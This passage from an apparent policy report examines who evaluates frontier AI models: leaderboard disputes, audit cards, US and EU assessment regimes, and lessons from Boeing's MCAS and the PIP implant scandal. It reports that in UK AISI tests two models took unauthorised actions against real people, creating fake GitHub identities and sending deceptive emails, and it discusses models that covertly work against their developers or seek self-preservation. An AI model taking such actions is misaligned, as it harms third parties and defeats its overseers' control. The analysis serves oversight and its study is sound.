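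How much a company can gain this way is in dispute. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for twenty versions. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap.

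They do overlap, but a company with several entries can take advantage of this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, so by a rough calculation the luckiest of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, which is much closer to Arena's estimate than to 100. Larger gains would require versions that differ in quality, and part of the gain would then be a real improvement, as Arena argues.

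The unequal access to data may matter more. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Companies that ran their own models received every prompt users sent to those models, while companies that used a third-party host often had to request a 20% share. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47.

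Arena replied that open models had a 40.9% share and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. The disagreement seems to be about labels, because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. The fully open-source models received 8.9%, and together the two groups received 38.6%. Arena also said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew about the option.

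Arena has since changed several of its rules. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, it promises a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the effect of luck. A company that gets an early score for a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This rule addresses another problem with Llama 4. Meta had entered a version customised to please voters, as Arena acknowledged in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). In its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also explains changes to its scoring, including a recent one that moved many models.

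But companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its score settles. Willison had complained that Arena's first response ignored the unpublished scores, which would help the public judge how well a company is doing. The new policy does not release them either. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under the platform's earlier name, reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models and about 400 public ones. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. It promises in LMArena's *New Product* that paying clients will get no preferential treatment, and publishing all private scores after a delay would be a convincing way to prove it.

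### Why publishing everything also fails

If a keeper published every test in full, later models could learn the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. For a safety test, the harm goes beyond an inflated score, because a model that has learned to pass a published honesty test may be no more honest elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues provide some evidence of how much familiarity with a test can help. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not prove that a company could gain as much in the public vote. This is a fair objection, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much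 better at one kind of test without improving much in general.

Even an unpublished test can stop being secret once it is used, because a developer that hosts the model may see the questions. Whoever keeps the test therefore needs a supply of new questions as well as secure storage for the old ones.

Withholding the details can also hide scoring errors. Every Eval Ever keeps scores in one file and stores questions, reference answers and the model's responses in an optional second file. Batzner and colleagues used such detailed records to discover that a small model called Pythia had officially scored zero on a reasoning test because the software had cut off its answers at the first line break. From the score alone, the model would have seemed unable to reason. But publishing these records for a test still in use would also reveal its answers.

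A keeper could publish scores and a few sample questions immediately, show the full files to approved researchers, and release the rest when the test is no longer in use. The keeper could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test on the first day, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. When the full test came out, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the questions had not been changed.

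Delayed release works less well for findings that help attackers, because a method for getting past a model's safeguards against biological misuse may still work years later on downloaded copies. The keeper could withhold the method and publish only the fact that evaluators found a serious weakness, the date they told the developer, and whether anyone has verified the fix.

### Audit cards

An audit card is a structured summary of the circumstances of an assessment, which evaluators can publish even if the evidence must stay secret. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

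Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. On average, the reports scored 1.25 on what they evaluated and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. Only three gave any details on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model. None stated when its findings would go out of date. Most of the 21 laws, standards and company policies examined did not ask for disclosure about access or integrity; two called for the former and eight for the latter.

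For an invented assessment of whether a model works covertly against its operators, part of the card might read as follows.

| Subject | On the public card | Kept confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Final model and two checkpoints, with chain of thought, for 15 working days | Transcripts and details of the secure environment |
| Refusals | The evaluators asked for training records; the developer refused, citing trade secrets | The training records |
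| Conflicts | The developer chose and paid the evaluators; one of the five left the developer eight months ago | That person's name |
| Omissions | The developer removed four passages, three for security and one for intellectual property; the evaluators consider one of them important to their conclusion | The four passages |
| Expiry | The findings lapse if the developer retrains the model or changes its monitoring | Nothing |

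A reader of this card would know that a favourable conclusion rests on tests of the model alone and that the report lacks one important piece of evidence, although they would not learn what the training records contain.

Evaluators can fill in such a card only if their contract lets them. In their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not have completed the line on omissions without the company's agreement. Careful reporting also takes time, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge is a burden for small organisations. A dishonest auditor can also enter false information. A repository's staff could check for this by comparing the card with the contract and the unredacted report, without publishing either. If the repository also required a card with every deposit, anyone could search for every assessment in which a developer had refused to provide training records, while the records stayed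 secret.

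## How governments decide who assesses AI models

Most audit cards would show that the developer chose the evaluators. Governments can change this by testing models themselves, accrediting the private organisations that test them, requiring developers to undergo an audit, or setting the terms on which assessors get access. A government can take on one of these roles without the others. For example, a law can require an audit but let the developer choose the auditor, and a state laboratory can be very good at testing models but have no right to access them.

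### The unpublished American review framework

In early June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. They finished it by the 1 August deadline. Two days later *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

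On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a variety of smaller companies. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that only a handful of companies were in the room.

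The public knows about the procedure from the June order and from people who attended. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models the framework covers, and the benchmarks behind that decision may be classified. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk".

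A developer can submit a covered model to the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and people from several parts of the administration will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which restrictions apply to the evaluator rather than the company's staff. But the review starts after training has ended, a weakness that Apollo identified in most outside testing.

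The framework also sets terms of access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the order envisages rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. OpenAI and its evaluators settle much the same matters by contract. The order would also give "trusted partners" early access to advanced models, but outsiders do not know who these partners are or whether foreign governments can be included.

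Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In the same month, though, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, and worked with the company on security before they became available again. Developers that saw this may not feel entirely free to decline a review.

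### The argument over secrecy

The order does not require officials to publish the framework, and the administration has not explained why it keeps the framework private. Semafor asked the White House and got no reply. Semafor also reported that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Smaller and open-source developers also have a commercial objection: they told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that carry a kind of government approval. But the framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which could also help their developers by leaving them with fewer obstacles than the market leaders. This exclusion is odd from a security point of view, because the models that worry Washington most include open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

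In September, more than two dozen organisations that seldom agree on technology policy sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and the signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen, a consumer group. They argued that the government owes the public an account of how it reviews models, that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, and that Congress should also know the terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

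The case for secrecy is that a published framework would show hostile governments and criminals what reviewers check and what they miss. The administration has not made this argument in public, but The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* considers it the best one available and notes that the coalition's letter does not address it. The article responds that officials could publish who reviews a model and on what timetable without publishing the tests. This seems right for most of the procedure. The exact threshold for coverage is harder to justify publishing because a developer that knew it could build a model that falls just short, although the companies most likely to do so are the ones that officials briefed.

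CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it appears not to have been released by early December.

### State testers who need permission

Government scientists were testing models well before the framework existed. In 2025, the US institute CAISI tested the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 and the safeguards around them. The UK's AISI tested similar areas and tried to break the safeguards. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation. These details come from a comparison of company practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The institute also asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given outside testers before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google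 DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five.

No British law obliges a developer to give AISI access to a model. AISI doesn't need developers' money, but like METR it relies on them to keep inviting it. The American government can use export controls as leverage. Britain has less leverage because most of the leading developers are American.

Voluntary access can still be extensive. In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not do. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it began building tighter network controls. A state laboratory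 is evidently no safer than a private one if its test environment fails to contain the models. Developers may cite the episode when they next negotiate over safeguards.

China has a similar arrangement. The developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked on evaluations of general safety with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry.

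### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, concerns private assessors. The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

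Under the Accord, the outside assessor examines "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The assessor does not have to judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI linked its November agreements to the Accord, but most of the work under those agreements fits this description poorly. The closest match is the assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR had agreed to only provisionally.

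Each company picks its own assessor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories will work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its controls checked by the same firm that helped design them. Desai's own firm sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules, but the omission is plain from the text. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, states the business interest openly, saying that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

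The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The assessors report to that committee. Nothing in the Accord entitles the government or the public to see the findings, so a company could fully comply without disclosing any of them.

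In October, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). According to the Accord, its steps might one day become law.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill before Congress that would make outside audits compulsory. It would create two audits for developers of different sizes, and it treats the choice of auditor differently in each.

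The first would apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but would have to show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Goodfire therefore could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, but it could audit OpenAI. Accenture's position is less clear, because a commercial partnership may not count as a financial interest.

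Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact material to protect, for example, trade secrets, security or public safety, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. The bill is slightly unclear about what officials would see. One clause requires the developer to send them the redacted report, while the general rule on redactions requires it to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. On a natural reading, this official would get both versions.

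The second audit would apply only to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would have a harder task than the first auditor, because it would judge whether a company's safety framework and practices are adequate. A company can follow its framework perfectly even if the framework is poor. Under the bill, the framework and practices are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The IVO would therefore have to assess a model's benefits, which safety evaluators are not especially qualified to do.

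To get a licence, an organisation would submit its methods, staff qualifications and proposed subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the detailed tests of independence to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment. Strict regulations could exclude many of the evaluators whose donors and former colleagues Bak-Coleman traced, while lenient ones would change little. Subcontracting could help, because a large audit firm could hold the licence and bring in specialists on scheming or biology, but those specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

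The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep risk at an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO good reason to document the problems it finds. But it would lose its licence only if someone else noticed the failure, and a model that covertly works against its developers might go undetected for years.

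An IVO would report at least every six months on the models a developer uses internally as well as those it sells. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no right to approve the text before the government received it. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff, and the IVO would describe in its report any significant limits on what it could see. These terms are considerably stronger than Apollo's at OpenAI.

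Supporters see the licence as the basis for a market. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Competition could well improve the methods, but the developer would still choose the IVO and could do so for reasons other than the quality of its methods.

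The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes an earlier draft, in which CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, with $100 million a year authorised from 2027 to 2029. The July bill instead gives this power to an Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. Expert panels would advise on individual licences, but the Under Secretary would decide. In either version, political appointments could influence who may audit.

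LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill and records its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it did not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

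### The states

State legislators had worked on the same question earlier. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and rewarded with some protection in injury lawsuits. The IVO is clearly similar, but the federal bill replaces the reward with a duty. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment would identify auditors to the state, but it is much weaker evidence of competence than a licence. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

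California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, which the FRONTIER Act would bring under federal control, according to Trahan's office. Federal law could also displace state rules before replacing them. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper warned in June that the wider draft from which the bill came could override three state laws on frontier developers. OpenAI's blueprint, reviewed by Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

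### The European Code's two exceptions

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code's safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm. Evaluators qualify through academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

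The Code is unusually specific about the access evaluators should get. Its examples are a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, the version with the fewest safety measures, relevant training data and past test results. Companies must also provide enough time, computing power and engineering support. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission, which addresses the worry that a developer could learn the questions by hosting the test.

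A company can go without an external evaluator in two situations. The first is when its model has already been shown to be about as safe as another that has passed assessment, which is sensible for a minor update if the comparison is honest. The second is when the company made reasonable efforts but could not secure a qualified evaluator. Only a few dozen organisations work in the field, so this will be true for some companies. But a company could also make its search more likely to fail by starting late, offering five days of access or proposing confidentiality terms that a careful evaluator would refuse. This second exception would be harder to abuse if the company had to publish what it had offered and to whom.

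The Code lets the company choose its evaluators, so it matters a great deal how "qualified" and "independent" are interpreted in practice. The AI Office's workshop on evaluator requirements was a step towards settling what these terms mean. An official list of qualified evaluators would make it easier to check a company's claim that none were available, but whoever kept the list would decide who could do the assessments.

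### How much choice developers keep

| Regime | Who picks the assessor | Who approves the assessor | How a developer could go without one | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework | The government, which does the review | No private assessor known to be involved | Not submit the model | Finished in August 2026, unpublished |
| UK AISI | The government, through its own institute | No private assessor involved | Refuse access | Operating |
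| White House Accord | The developer | Nobody outside the company | Break a voluntary promise | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Nobody, though the bill sets conditions | Stay below the size threshold | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed organisations | The Under Secretary | Stay below a higher threshold | Same bill |
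| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer, under the Code's criteria | Show comparable safety, or fail to find an evaluator after reasonable efforts | In use by companies that signed |

Only direct government testing takes the choice of assessor away from the developer, and developers can decline it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to be assessed but let them choose among the licensed organisations. None of these regimes both requires an assessment and has someone other than the developer choose the assessor.

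Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Dario Amodei's proposal as a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would begin with voluntary reviews by a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

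Gujarat's certified auditors often falsified readings when the factories they audited chose and paid them, so licensing auditors is probably a poor substitute for preventing companies from choosing their own. The FRONTIER Act has one advantage over that system, since an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to examine the same company continuously and could not do its job by inventing a few measurements. But an IVO that loses a client the size of OpenAI might lose most of its income.

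The Under Secretary might, for a while, in effect choose the largest developers' assessor, although the bill does not give the Under Secretary that role. The duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with room for a client. If only one organisation had a licence by then, the largest developers would all have to hire it. Each further licence would give them more choice.

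## Company-appointed assessors in aviation and medical devices

A law that lets AI developers choose among licensed assessors would resemble long-standing arrangements in aviation and medical devices. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the government's safety certification. In Europe, medical device makers hire the private firms that decide whether their products can go on sale. Each system has had a disaster that investigators or courts examined in detail, and their findings help distinguish the harm caused by letting a company pick its assessor from the harm caused by poor information and weak supervision.

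### How the FAA delegates certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves an aircraft in two stages. It issues a type certificate when it finds that a new design meets the safety rules. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Since 1958 the law has allowed the FAA to authorise private individuals and companies, known as designees, to do parts of this work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the transportation secretary set up a committee to review the process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) puts the number of designees at about 7,500, compared with about 1,340 staff in the FAA's own certification service.

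A large manufacturer such as Boeing does the delegated work through an internal unit, under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). At the start of a project, the company and the FAA agree on certification plans, which set out how the company will show that each part of the aircraft complies with the rules. The FAA keeps some plans and delegates the rest, relying heavily on the company's description of the design. For the delegated plans, authorised employees review the tests and documents and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies. They cannot grant exemptions or approve unproven technology. An FAA team audits the unit in detail every two years and can directly examine any part of its work.

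Boeing pays these employees, but they have to represent the FAA while they do its work. Aviación al Día (2025) cites a 2024 report that put their number at more than 1,000.

The Special Committee defends delegation by arguing that engineers who work with a new technology every day know it better than officials who left industry years ago, and that the FAA can reserve its limited staff for novel or critical systems. A regulator that did everything itself would build up a backlog, which could also delay safety improvements. Delegation also saves taxpayers money, since the manufacturer pays its own designees. Canada and the EU also delegate some of this work.

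The committee also points to the safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell from 80.9 in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. The 2019 figure evidently leaves out foreign airlines. Both MAX crashes happened that financial year and killed 346 people, which would have raised the rate to roughly 35, given about a billion American passengers a year. The record is still very good for a country that relied on designees throughout.

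### What Boeing did not tell the FAA about MCAS

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The FAA therefore concentrated on what had changed. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

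The FAA initially delegated 35 of the 93 certification plans for the 737 Max to Boeing. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

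The fullest account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, but they had internal emails, interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records to draw on.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised employees who knew of the test told the FAA |
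| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training; an authorised employee agreed | The committee found no evidence that the employee passed this on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | Hours later, officials who did not know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
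| 2016 | An authorised employee questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activation and what faulty sensor data would do | The employee did not inform the FAA |

In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false reading set off the same system.

The House committee accepts that employees broke no regulation in some of the cases where they stayed silent, and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, although federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The redesign is harder to excuse, because Boeing never submitted certification documents on the change. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) recounts this from a timeline by the transportation department's inspector general. However, according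 to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, while the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that included several countries' aviation regulators, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the documents Boeing sent to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA understood too little about MCAS to judge how Boeing proposed to certify it. The FAA also needed the missing information to decide what to delegate, so the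 gap harmed both its review of Boeing's proposal and its delegation decisions.

AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that extensive delegation is compatible with safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. The panel also recommended reviewing whether the FAA office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists, and it found "undue pressures" on Boeing's authorised employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

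FAA staff also came under pressure. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. The Special Committee was much less critical and called the certification system effective, but its mandate was to improve the process, not to find fault.

In 2021 the transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the ODA structure did not make Boeing's authorised employees independent enough. Disciplining people who broke the rules would not have fixed either problem.

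### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's authority today

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA approves the individual members of an ODA unit, and company managers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before it delegates the approval.

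The FAA had already changed its approach when it recertified the MAX in November 2020. HSToday reports that the agency itself decided whether the design changes complied with the rules, rather than delegating those decisions to Boeing. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A regulator that takes back delegated work can still be influenced if it relies on the manufacturer's cooperation.

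An expert panel required by the Act later made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Another MAX had already had an in-flight emergency in January 2024. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective.

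The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority in 2022 for three years instead of the five that Boeing wanted, and in May 2025 for another three. It separately withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months the quality findings were comparable whoever issued the certificates, so the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

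Alternating weeks was a sensible test, similar to the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors, but it tested only whether Boeing's staff could tell if a finished aircraft matched its design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have passed every MAX correctly and the aircraft would still have been dangerous.

### How device makers hire a notified body

In Europe, the manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device, such as a breast implant, applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. No central agency approves them. The manufacturer picks the body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The body reviews the design documents and the manufacturer's quality system, its procedures for making every device to the approved standard. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can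 use the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. The body then returns periodically to check that the manufacturer still follows the approved procedures.

Notified bodies compete for clients, and a certificate from the most lenient has the same legal force as one from the strictest. A manufacturer that expects trouble from one body can therefore go to another, including one abroad. As a result, a national authority that supervises its notified bodies badly puts patients in other countries at risk.

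### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection group, to audit its quality system. PIP then filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. TÜV announced its visits to the factory in advance, did not examine PIP's business records and did not have the implants tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after an unusual number of reports of ruptured implants.

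PIP became insolvent, so patients turned to TÜV for compensation. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. She claimed €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not buying the approved silicone.

The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required of TÜV. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. This is a weak safeguard against fraud, because an auditor who doesn't read business records is unlikely to find such evidence.

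The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, describe this as sending the question back to the national courts. Those courts did not agree on the answer. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in a health insurer's case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable. In France, a commercial court in Toulon ruled against TÜV in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled for it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. The Paris appeal court then found TÜV negligent in 2021. A patient's chance of compensation therefore depended on where and when she sued, and for years a notified body could not know what a careless audit might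 cost it.

### Stricter rules and too few assessors

In 2013 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The Schmitt ruling then raised doubts about whether such visits were needed, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

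The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the ruling, required notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, on dates they keep secret, and to test samples of the product. Such a visit might well have exposed PIP, though a fraud could still run for almost five years before the first one.

The regulation also tightened supervision. Experts from the Commission and other member states take part in assessing a notified body before a country can designate it, and the national authority must review it every year afterwards. Manufacturers can still choose their notified body, and so can still look for a lenient one, but they cannot apply to two at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. If a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified body must tell the others.

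These reforms led to a shortage of notified bodies. Each one had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and some left the business. Those that remained had to check more on each device and reassess thousands of products that already had certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because notified bodies lacked the capacity to finish in time. Devices with certificates from the weaker system could stay on sale for years longer than planned. The shortage may have had one benefit, since a notified body with a waiting list has less reason to fear losing a client.

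### Choice, information and supervision

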